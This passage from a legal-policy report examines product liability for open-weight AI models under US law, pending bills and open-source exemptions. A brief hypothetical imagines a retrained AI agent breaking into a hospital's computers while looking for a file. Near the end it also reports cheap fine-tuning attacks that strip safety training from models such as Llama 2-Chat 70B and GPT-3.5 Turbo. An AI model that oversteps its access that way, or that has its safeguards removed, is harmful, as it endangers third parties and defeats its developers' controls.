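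6. **Update policy.** Say where users can report faults, how the publisher will announce corrections and when support will end. Keep old versions identifiable by date, even after withdrawing them, so that an expert can later test the one that caused an accident. This prevents the publisher from overlooking a reported danger or leaving it online without a warning. A volunteer should promise only what they can keep up: "I read reports about once a month" is safer than a promise of prompt fixes that stop after the first summer.

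## Assessing exposure in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. Congress has passed no law on liability for AI or open-source software, so a publisher's exposure depends mainly on product liability rules that state courts developed for cars, drugs and machine tools. Those rules contain no open-source exemption, but some of their limits protect volunteers. A few states have added duties for the developers of the largest models, and members of Congress have proposed many more.

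### Whom product liability law reaches

Most state courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products dates from 1998, but they are free to depart from it. The volume's first section, as the law professor Ausness quotes it, applies to anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". Posting a hobby model is not a business, so Lena would probably not be strictly liable in the United States. A university lab that publishes weights alongside a paper can make the same argument, but it is weaker if the lab also charges companies to license its models.

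A company can't escape strict liability just by charging nothing. Under section 20, a business that provides products without selling them still distributes them if it provides them to promote another commercial activity. Model weights released for free to attract customers to a paid service fit this description closely. Such a release would probably be treated the same way under the EU directive, which gives the example of a sponsoring campaign.

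Under Section 18 of the current Restatement, an "as is" clause, liability cap or waiver doesn't defeat a valid product liability claim against a commercial supplier of new products for harm to a person. The seller of a diagnostic app may therefore disclaim every warranty under the Uniform Commercial Code and still have to compensate an injured patient. Strict liability was already separate from warranty law in the 1965 Restatement. According to a comment on that version, reproduced in Sophia's *Problems with Strict Products Liability*, strict liability is "not governed by the provisions of the Uniform Commercial Code".

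The clause still has some value for companies because section 18 doesn't cover claims for property damage. If a defective model crashes a farm's spraying drone into a worker, the clause may defeat the farm's claim for the drone but not the worker's claim for a broken arm. The clause matters more in Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia, whose courts haven't adopted strict product liability in tort. Claimants there rely on negligence and warranty, so they are more likely to have to dispute a disclaimer's validity.

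Under American strict liability, a supplier is liable however careful it was if one copy of a product departs from its intended design, as a corrupted model file would. But most model errors occur in every copy, because all copies have the same weights, and courts would probably treat them as design defects. Under section 2 of the Restatement, the claimant must then show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts in some states instead consider how safe ordinary consumers expect the product to be. Under either test, the dispute resembles an argument about whether the company was careless.

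### Components and altered copies

An open-weight model that injures someone is usually a component of another party's product. Section 5 of the Restatement makes a commercial supplier of a component liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating it and the combination is defective.

In the 1990s, patients sued DuPont after jaw implants that another company had made with DuPont's Teflon broke down inside them. Federal appeals courts ruled for DuPont, which had supplied a sound material with many uses and had not designed the implants. The publisher of a general-purpose language model can compare its model to Teflon. The comparison is good if a customer uses the model to calculate insulin doses without testing whether it can, but bad if a company publishes a pedestrian-detection model that often misses pedestrians,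 since that component is itself defective.

Two New York cases show how courts might treat a model that someone has altered. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics-moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a design that the employer had substantially changed. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard.

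Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model resembles cutting the hole in the gate in *Robinson*. The publisher can rely on that case, but the claimant can answer that the publisher knew how easily people remove such safeguards. *Liriano* helps the claimant only if a warning would have changed what the user did. Someone who strips out a safeguard to get help with a weapon already knows the danger, but a small firm that downloads the stripped version without realising what it lacks might have heeded a warning. Other states hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they could foresee.

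### Have courts treated AI software as a product?

Section 19 of the Restatement defines products as tangible goods in commercial distribution. Other things count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Before chatbots, courts had mostly applied this test to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be one if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

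In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), an appeals court rejected a claim about the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The plaintiff's son had been killed, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released after using the formula. The appeals court held that the formula was not a product under New Jersey law, because the foundation that developed it had not distributed it commercially and because information and guidance are not tangible goods.

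AI companies now have to deal with *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, had become dependent on an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, and he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume the mother's allegations were true.

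The developer argued that product liability law didn't apply to software. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). But the ruling treats the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

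This line is easy to draw for a missing age check, which is a feature of the app, but much harder to draw for a language model's replies, because training determines both how the model behaves and what it writes. Someone who publishes only weights has no age check to leave out, so a claimant would have to challenge the training or the outputs. The publisher of a chat model could argue that the outputs are expressions, though this argument would hardly be available to the publisher of a vision model that stops a mower's blade.

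The defendants also relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech. The judge let them assert their users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. A publisher of code can also cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, in which an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights are harder to defend on this ground, since nobody writes them to communicate with a reader. Even where the First Amendment applies, it wouldn't necessarily rule out damages for a physical injury.

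Commentators disagree about how much *Garcia* will matter. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* (AI Laws) concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Eric Goldman's blog) warns that early victories like this may give claimants false hope, but also that lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry. *Product Liability and Safety* (Chambers, 2026) places the case in a wider trend of courts examining individual functions of social media platforms instead of asking whether software as a whole is a product.

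The parties in *Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits in which courts have to apply "product", "defect" and "design choices" to AI. Three of them concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product and that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal uses facts the chatbot provides. The second argument is stronger than the one in *Garcia* because supplying facts is closer to what the mushroom encyclopedia did.

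Public authorities have also begun to sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI on 14 October. An "as is" clause is no defence against these complaints.

### What the cases mean for open releases

None of these cases concerned downloadable weights or open-source software. Character Technologies and OpenAI run their chatbots on servers they control, so they can change a model after a complaint. *Rodgers* is the closest to an open release, because a foundation had offered its formula to courts without selling it. A foundation or university could use the decision to argue that its release was not commercial. But the judge used the formula only as advice, whereas many models act without anyone reviewing their output.

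In *Garcia*, the mother also claimed that Google had supplied a component, because the founders had worked on a Google language model called LaMDA before they left. According to the judge, Google had not supplied a component if the founders had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. The judge compared this situation to an earlier case in which the manufacturer of a brand-name drug was not a component supplier, even though a maker of generic drugs had copied the drug's label.

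The claim survived because the mother alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had provided chips and cloud services that the app could not exist without. The judge held that this could amount to substantial participation in integrating Google's models into the app.

Publishers of open weights can cite the passage on public technology, but it mainly protects people who publish research. A company that learns a technique from a published paper builds its own model, while one that downloads weights installs the file the publisher made, along with any defects. That file looks much more like a component than a copied label does. The more useful lesson for publishers of weights is to avoid close involvement with any one customer, because a company that posts a model and answers questions on a public forum participates less in a product's design than one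 whose engineers help a customer install it.

#### Nadia's accident under American law

Suppose an American firm had sold Nadia the cycling app in a state that follows the Restatement. She would first have to persuade the court that the app is a product. Her chances are good because her complaint is about the app's failure to beep, not about any idea it expressed. She would then have to show a reasonable alternative design. She could point to the Dutch lab's original weights, which missed far fewer bollards and were free to download.

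The app firm might reply that the further training improved detection of moving cars from 85% to 95%, and that cars are more dangerous to cyclists than bollards. The court would have to weigh one improvement against the other. Under the EU directive, Nadia could use the same comparison, but she wouldn't have to prove that a better design existed.

The company that trained the model further could be liable for a defective component. The lab would have a good defence, because it was not in the business of distributing products. This allocation of liability is close to the European one, although no American legislature has adopted it for open-source software.

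### The federal view of open-source authors

The White House came close to endorsing that allocation in March 2023. President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed to make companies liable for insecure software and to stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. The strategy said responsibility should fall on those best able to prevent harm, not on the open-source developer of a component that a company builds into a commercial product. A safe harbour would have protected companies from liability if they followed secure development practices.

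The strategy was a plan without legal force, so an author can't use it as a defence. The Biden administration consulted lawyers and academics about possible rules but never sent Congress a bill. Instead, it required vendors selling to the federal government to attest that they had developed their software securely. The Trump administration cut back these requirements in June 2025 and withdrew the government-wide attestation rule in January 2026. Its March 2026 cyber strategy emphasises lighter regulation and omits the proposal to protect open-source authors while holding vendors liable.

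The Great American AI Act, a congressional draft that appeared in June 2026, would have supported the maintainers of critical open-source software, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That support could make accidents less likely, but it would not have changed who pays for them. The draft would also have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on developing the most capable models, while leaving state product liability law in place.

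### California and the dispute over derivative models

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers responsible for some altered copies of their models. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such a model from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million in damage to infrastructure.

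The same duty extended to derivatives, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tuned copies. Someone who fine-tuned the model became a developer in their own right only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If a company spent $200,000 on removing a model's safeguards, the original developer would still have been responsible for having taken reasonable care against that possibility. The bill also voided contract terms that waived this responsibility or shifted it to users, so an "as is" clause would not have protected the developer.

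The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would punish original developers for other people's misuse and lead them to stop releasing models openly. Supporters answered that the bill required reasonable care, not perfect control, and that the duty to be able to shut down a model covered only copies under the developer's control.

The two sides disagreed most about models that no precaution could make safe once the weights were public. For such a model, reasonable care could mean not releasing it. Opponents regarded this as a hidden ban on open release, while supporters thought a developer who expected mass casualties should keep the weights private. For a less dangerous model, reasonable care might have required only testing it before release and fine-tuning it to see what others could make it do.

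Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated reason was that it focused on the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The veto left open who is responsible for derivative models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates transparency. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a covered developer only if its own training passes the threshold.

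These duties also apply to openly released models, since letting others copy and modify a model counts as deploying it. However, few open-source developers use enough computation in training to be covered. The 70-billion-parameter model that served as an example for the AI Act took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about one-sixteenth of California's threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar as amended and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since joined the two states, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. IAPP's *A View from DC* puts their maximum penalties at $1 million to $3 million.

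None of this money goes to injured people, and the laws in California and New York don't create a right to sue. They may still help a claimant indirectly. If a developer promises in its published framework to test for a certain danger and then skips the test, the framework becomes evidence of carelessness. Since January 2026, another California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It has no open-source exception, but defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

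### Bills that would change who can sue

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over AI and classify AI systems as products. Stone's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability among the possible claims against developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to model legislation from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state lawmakers.

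The AI LEAD Act would reach further than the Restatement because it has no open-source exemption and isn't confined to businesses. In the text that the Senate Judiciary Committee published, a deployer is anyone who operates an AI system for "personal or commercial use", and a deployer who substantially modifies the system can be liable as a developer. Omar, who retrained Lena's model for his own mower, is not a manufacturer under the EU directive, but he might be liable to Ruth as a developer under the bill.

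The proposed AI LEAD Act would bar companies from using contracts to waive rights under the bill or unreasonably limit their liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after its enactment, even if the harm or conduct came earlier. It could therefore apply to a lawsuit over weights posted in 2023, when their author could not have taken the bill into account.

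Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act takes a similar approach. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes it as a discussion draft. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, claimants could recover for financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish as well as physical injury. They would not have to prove that a better design was available if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill would cover much of the chatbot harm that the EU directive leaves out.

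Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (2025) would move the law in the opposite direction by giving developers immunity when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, developers would have to publish the model card and design specifications for the model and keep both up to date. Reckless developers would lose the immunity. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would override state claims wherever the immunity applies, but not claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

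Suppose a radiologist relies on a model that misses a tumour. Under the RISE Act, the patient would have to sue the radiologist, who may have had no way to detect the error. The publisher's protection would depend on its documentation, not its licence. An open-source author with a careful model card might qualify, but one who posted only weights and an MIT licence would not. The bill is poorly suited to modified models because, if the hospital retrained the model, the original model card would no longer describe what the radiologist used.

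States have also considered both expanding and limiting developers' liability. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to people who had not used the model, if the model did something that would be a tort if a human did it. That would have helped bystanders like Ruth. In Illinois, SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, offered the largest developers a safe harbour even for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people. A developer would have qualified if it published safety and transparency documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Illinois enacted its transparency law instead.

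The Illinois safe harbour's conditions were too weak to justify the protection it offered, since a developer could meet them with an honest but inadequate safety protocol. It would not have protected open-source volunteers, because it covered only developers of the most expensive models.

The most detailed plan for open weights comes from an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, whose *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and harm such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. A developer who releases weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by derivative models. Universities, companies that build the model into their own products,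 and end users would be exempt.

The five-year limit partly answers the objection that an open release creates endless liability. The word "foreseeable" might limit the developer's liability less than it appears, since people in the field know that safeguards get removed. The model bill would also void contracts that require others to indemnify the developer. It would not help Nadia, because a single broken hip does not qualify as a catastrophe.

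The table compares these proposals with the laws now in force.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Covers | Effect of open release | Can a contract waive the duty? | Who answers for modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement rules | Case law in most states | Businesses that distribute products | None, if the release promotes a business | Not for injuries | Depends on the change and the state |
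| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | None | No | Original developer, unless the fine-tuning is very large |
| SB 53, California | In force | Developers above 10^26 operations | None | No | Fine-tuner only if its own training passes the threshold |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | None | No | Similar to SB 53 |
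| AI LEAD Act | Introduced, not passed | Developers and deployers of any size | None | No | Anyone who substantially modifies the system |
| RISE Act | Introduced, not passed | Developers of tools for professionals | Immunity depends on documentation | The statute itself limits liability | No special rule |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposal for legislators | Developers above 10^26 operations | Liability for five years | No | Original developer and other frontier developers in the chain |

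None of these texts grants an exemption for open licensing. Those that spare small developers use compute, cost or revenue thresholds, or exempt universities. An American legislator can therefore protect volunteers without having to define which releases count as open source, a question that causes much trouble in Europe.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

Congress moved slowly for most of 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. The autumn's proposals were bolder and show a change in how federal legislators view state law.

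Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July to set uniform national standards and spare companies from differing state rules. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. By December, the three leading proposals left stronger state laws in place.

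*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
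- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and it matters most for liability. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service lists the release of the draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could give injured people stronger rights.

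These proposals concern the most advanced models, so authors like Lena are not their target. The power to block a release matters more when a company publishes such a model's weights than when it hosts the model, because the company can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Regulators will therefore probably ask for stronger evidence of safety before they allow an open release.

A licence could not waive the approval that the MONITOR Act requires. It would also give developers almost no protection from the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which protects third parties.

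Modified copies are the hardest case for that rule. Suppose a company publishes an AI agent's weights, a stranger retrains the agent to be more persistent, and the retrained agent breaks into a hospital's computers while looking for a file. The company can argue that the stranger's model did this, while the hospital can argue that the ability to break in came from the original. Legislators could divide responsibility by the size of the modification, as SB 1047 did. They could also base it on whether the original shows the same behaviour in tests, which would be fairer to the publisher because a small modification can change a model's behaviour completely.

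Trahan has drafted a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to clarify developers' liability when their AI agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day in October.

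None of these federal proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. An American publisher who releases a model this winter should plan for state product liability law to apply to that release.

### When the developer is in China

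All of these rules matter only if a claimant can reach the developer. That is doubtful when the model comes from abroad. Some American companies, such as Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use open-weight models from China.

An American who wants to sue a Chinese developer faces three obstacles, the first of which is jurisdiction. A state court usually has jurisdiction only if the developer directed its business at that state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-shearing machine from an English manufacturer injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer there, although it had sold its machines through an American distributor. A developer who posts weights for anyone to download has an even stronger argument that it didn't target any particular state.

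The claimant must also deliver the lawsuit through China's official channels, which can take a year or more. If the claimant wins, the judgment is worth little unless the developer has assets in the United States or a Chinese court enforces it, which Chinese courts have rarely done. These obstacles may protect a Chinese developer better than the "as is" clause in its licence.

The AI LEAD Act would remove one of these obstacles. It would bar a foreign developer from making an AI system available in the United States until it named an agent there to receive lawsuits, and the Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents. This would make it easier to start a lawsuit but not to collect damages. The ban would also have little effect on model weights that Americans had already downloaded.

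The agent requirement might burden harmless foreigners more than large companies. Read literally, it would apply to Lena if she posted her mower model on a site that Americans use. A Chinese technology company can easily pay for an agent, but a German hobbyist would probably block American users or stop publishing. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the requirement to businesses or to models above a certain size.

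For now, the injured person's best defendant is the American company that built the foreign model into its product. That company is liable as the manufacturer of the finished product and can't avoid liability by blaming a foreign supplier. Even a company that only sold the product may have to pay. Texas, for example, normally protects sellers who didn't make the product, but not if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the jurisdiction of Texas courts.

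A claimant might also sue the American website that hosts the weights. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery that a third-party seller had supplied through its marketplace. Courts in several other states have disagreed. A site that hosts models has a better defence than Amazon did if it doesn't charge for downloads. It could also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from many claims over content that other people provide. Whether model weights count as "content" is uncertain, and Blackburn's draft would repeal the section.

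If an American company chooses a Chinese model because it is free and the model injures someone, the company will probably have to pay all the damages, since it can rarely recover a share from the developer. The company should test the model as if it had built it, keep a copy of the exact version it used, and check that its insurance covers errors in foreign components.

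## Judging whether exemptions protect research or leave a safety gap

When an American company builds a free Chinese model into its product, the company usually pays for any injuries because the developer is out of reach. The EU has deliberately chosen a similar result by exempting non-commercial open-source developers from strict liability and making the companies that build their work into products pay instead. Supporters of such exemptions think they keep volunteers and universities publishing. Critics answer that they give developers less reason to be careful when deciding whether to release a model that nobody can recall. The strength of each case depends mainly on how much harm a release could do and whether that harm would come from identifiable companies or unknown people.

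### How little authors earn from what they give away

The economic case for an exemption rests on the gap between what a free release is worth to others and what its author gets from it. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to measure the value of open-source software in a Harvard Business School paper. According to The Decoder, they estimated that rewriting all widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the packages had to write its own.

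The larger figure, $8.8 trillion, overstates the benefit, because without free software, companies would buy shared products instead of each writing the same code. But even if the true benefit were a hundredth of that figure, it would be about 20 times the cost of writing the code. Neither figure measures what developers earn.

Nagle and Daniel Yue later studied AI models on OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many competing models. Closed models had about 80% of the usage and 96% of the revenue, according to ITPro, so open models earned about a sixth as much per unit of use. That revenue goes first to the company running the model, which may not be its developer. Yet open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, as MIT Sloan reports. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports a much higher open-weight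 share of usage, 69.1%, in a later snapshot of the same service.

An author who receives little of the benefit but must pay for all the harm will hold back some releases that are worth making. This reasoning is weaker for companies, because an open release brings them benefits beyond users and free improvements. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how an open release can also attract talented researchers and make a competitor's paid product less valuable.

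### Are integrators the right people to pay?

Supporters also argue that integrators can prevent and insure against harm more cheaply than authors can, because they know what their products do and how many they have sold.

A reader of the Hansen Partnership blog illustrated the insurance problem with a $100 digital locker. A customer buys one, stores $4 billion of bitcoin in it and loses everything through a bug. If the maker had to insure against such losses, every locker might cost $50,000. Only the customer knows what is in the locker, so the customer can insure it more cheaply. This argument applies well to integrators, who choose how to use a component, but not to pedestrians, who have no such choice.

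Many integrators don't yet do the security work that this argument depends on. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026), a survey of about 200 manufacturers for the Linux Foundation, found that 51% usually wait for the project to release a fix when an open-source component has a vulnerability, and only 34% regularly assess the security of the components they use. Opponents of exemptions can use these numbers to argue that someone upstream must be responsible. But the numbers also suggest that manufacturers have had too little reason to check, which is an argument for making them liable.

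The Log4Shell vulnerability of 2021 supports the second reading. In TechRadar's *The EU's Product Liability Directive could kill open source*, Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype recalls that the fix took 24 hours, yet 30–40% of downloads were still of the vulnerable version when he wrote. Volunteers can publish a fix but can't make companies install it, so threatening volunteers with lawsuits would not have protected those companies' customers.

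An exemption doesn't stop integrators from passing work back to authors. *Open Source Maintainers Feeling the Weight of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act* (Gooding, 2025) describes a formal request from a Fortune 500 company to Daniel Stenberg, the volunteer who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. The company wanted detailed security information about an old version, although it had no relationship with him. Stenberg could ignore the request, but a less experienced volunteer might not know that.

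### Does liability drive authors away?

In 2023 several open-source organisations predicted that developers would withdraw from Europe. Fox expected many projects to become unavailable there. The Open Source Initiative's *The Cyber Resilience Act introduces uncertainty and risk* predicted that developers without access to lawyers would take their source code down. GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023) warned that one draft would have regulated any project in which a company's employee had the right to change the code, so projects might ban such employees. All three were commenting on drafts that legislators later softened, so their predictions can't show how developers will react to the final laws.

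In Lawson's survey, 109 non-commercial developers answered whether the Cyber Resilience Act made them reconsider contributing to open source. Of these, 58% said they would continue as usual, 22% were concerned but would continue for now, and 6% (about seven people) were thinking about reducing or stopping their work. These shares had hardly changed in a year. The survey measured intentions rather than actual departures, and it probably missed people who had already left.

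Many more developers were confused than wanted to leave. Of those surveyed, 61% didn't know whether the Act could apply to them, and 59% said clear information would reassure them. In inno³'s *CRA and Open Source*, a French survey with only 70 respondents, the main worry was also liability, including the unclear line between volunteers and commercial suppliers. A legislator could therefore keep some volunteers by explaining an existing exemption better, without widening it.

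Companies have kept some releases out of Europe. Tencent's (2025) licence for its image model Hunyuan Image 3.0 does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent gives no reason in the licence, and liability is only one possible motive alongside the AI Act, copyright and data protection. In 2026, only months before the new Product Liability Directive was due to apply, the company released its model Hy3 under Apache 2.0, and European users thanked it on the download page for removing the regional block. One company's decision is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the directive deterred Tencent.

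The evidence about universities consists of arguments about what the law could require. Wernick and Meding point out that researchers who lose the AI Act's research exemption would face the same duties as Google or Meta. For a high-risk system, they would have to maintain a risk management process after publication, even though the doctoral student who built the system may have left by then. This would be a strong reason not to publish, but Wernick and Meding don't report how many researchers have held back work because of it.

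#### What happened to medical implants

The best evidence that liability can make suppliers withdraw comes from the jaw-implant lawsuits against DuPont. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines how those lawsuits affected the rest of the implant industry. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and patients sued its supplier DuPont because DuPont could pay. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and its suppliers were also sued. Suppliers of polymers and silicone then began to withdraw from the implant market, cutting off even makers whose devices had caused no trouble.

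Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This difference makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing interest in implants. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from fewer product failures.

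Congress responded in 1998 by exempting suppliers that took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. This is encouraging for supporters of an open-source exemption, although Galasso and Luo present the recovery as an illustration rather than a precise estimate of the law's effect.

The case resembles open-weight AI in important ways. DuPont earned very little from implants, and its customers could go bankrupt. The prospect of long, uncertain litigation deterred suppliers even though DuPont won in the appeals courts. But polymer suppliers could stop deliveries, whereas existing copies of an open-weight model stay in use after its developer withdraws it. The study found no fall in polymer patenting, even at DuPont. An AI developer in the same position might therefore continue its research but keep hospitals from using its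 models.

Liability doesn't usually have such an effect. Galasso and Luo cite two large studies in which higher liability was associated with more research spending or more patents, partly because it rewards safer designs. Their own study of medical device lawsuits, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found fewer new products in the device categories that attracted lawsuits, but no slowdown in firms' patenting, and signs that firms developed safer devices. The evidence supports protecting suppliers of general-purpose components, who earn little from risky uses, much more than it supports exempting a company that sells the finished product.

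### Why open weights are different from other free software

Bugs in ordinary open-source software also survive in old copies, but a capable AI model poses a greater risk because people can deliberately use it to cause harm. There can also be a very large number of copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI can't take back, has more than 3 million downloads a month.

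*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that a flaw in a popular model can make many products fail in the same way. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself and so has little reason to exaggerate the risks.

Removing a model's safeguards takes little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred training examples. People have published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. Further training on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so some people disable them by accident.

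Closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers train them further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that used ten examples and cost less than $0.20. But a company that hosts its model can at least close the attacker's account.

Some precautions work better than safeguards added after training, and only the original developer can take them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a study in which developers removed texts on biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was then more than 10 times as resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added in later training. This result weakens the argument that integrators should bear all the liability. An integrator can test a model and restrict its own product, but it can't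 remove the dangerous knowledge from copies that others download.

Holding the person who misuses a model liable is fair but often pointless, because that person may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Someone with €10,000 who causes €1 million of damage can pay only 1% of it. Galasso and Luo cite theoretical work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier on products whose users harm others and can't pay, which found that making the manufacturer cover what users can't pay can be the best rule under certain conditions. Making only users liable can be better if users differ greatly or know things that the manufacturer doesn't. Open-weight models have extremely varied users, so the theory doesn't clearly favour either rule.

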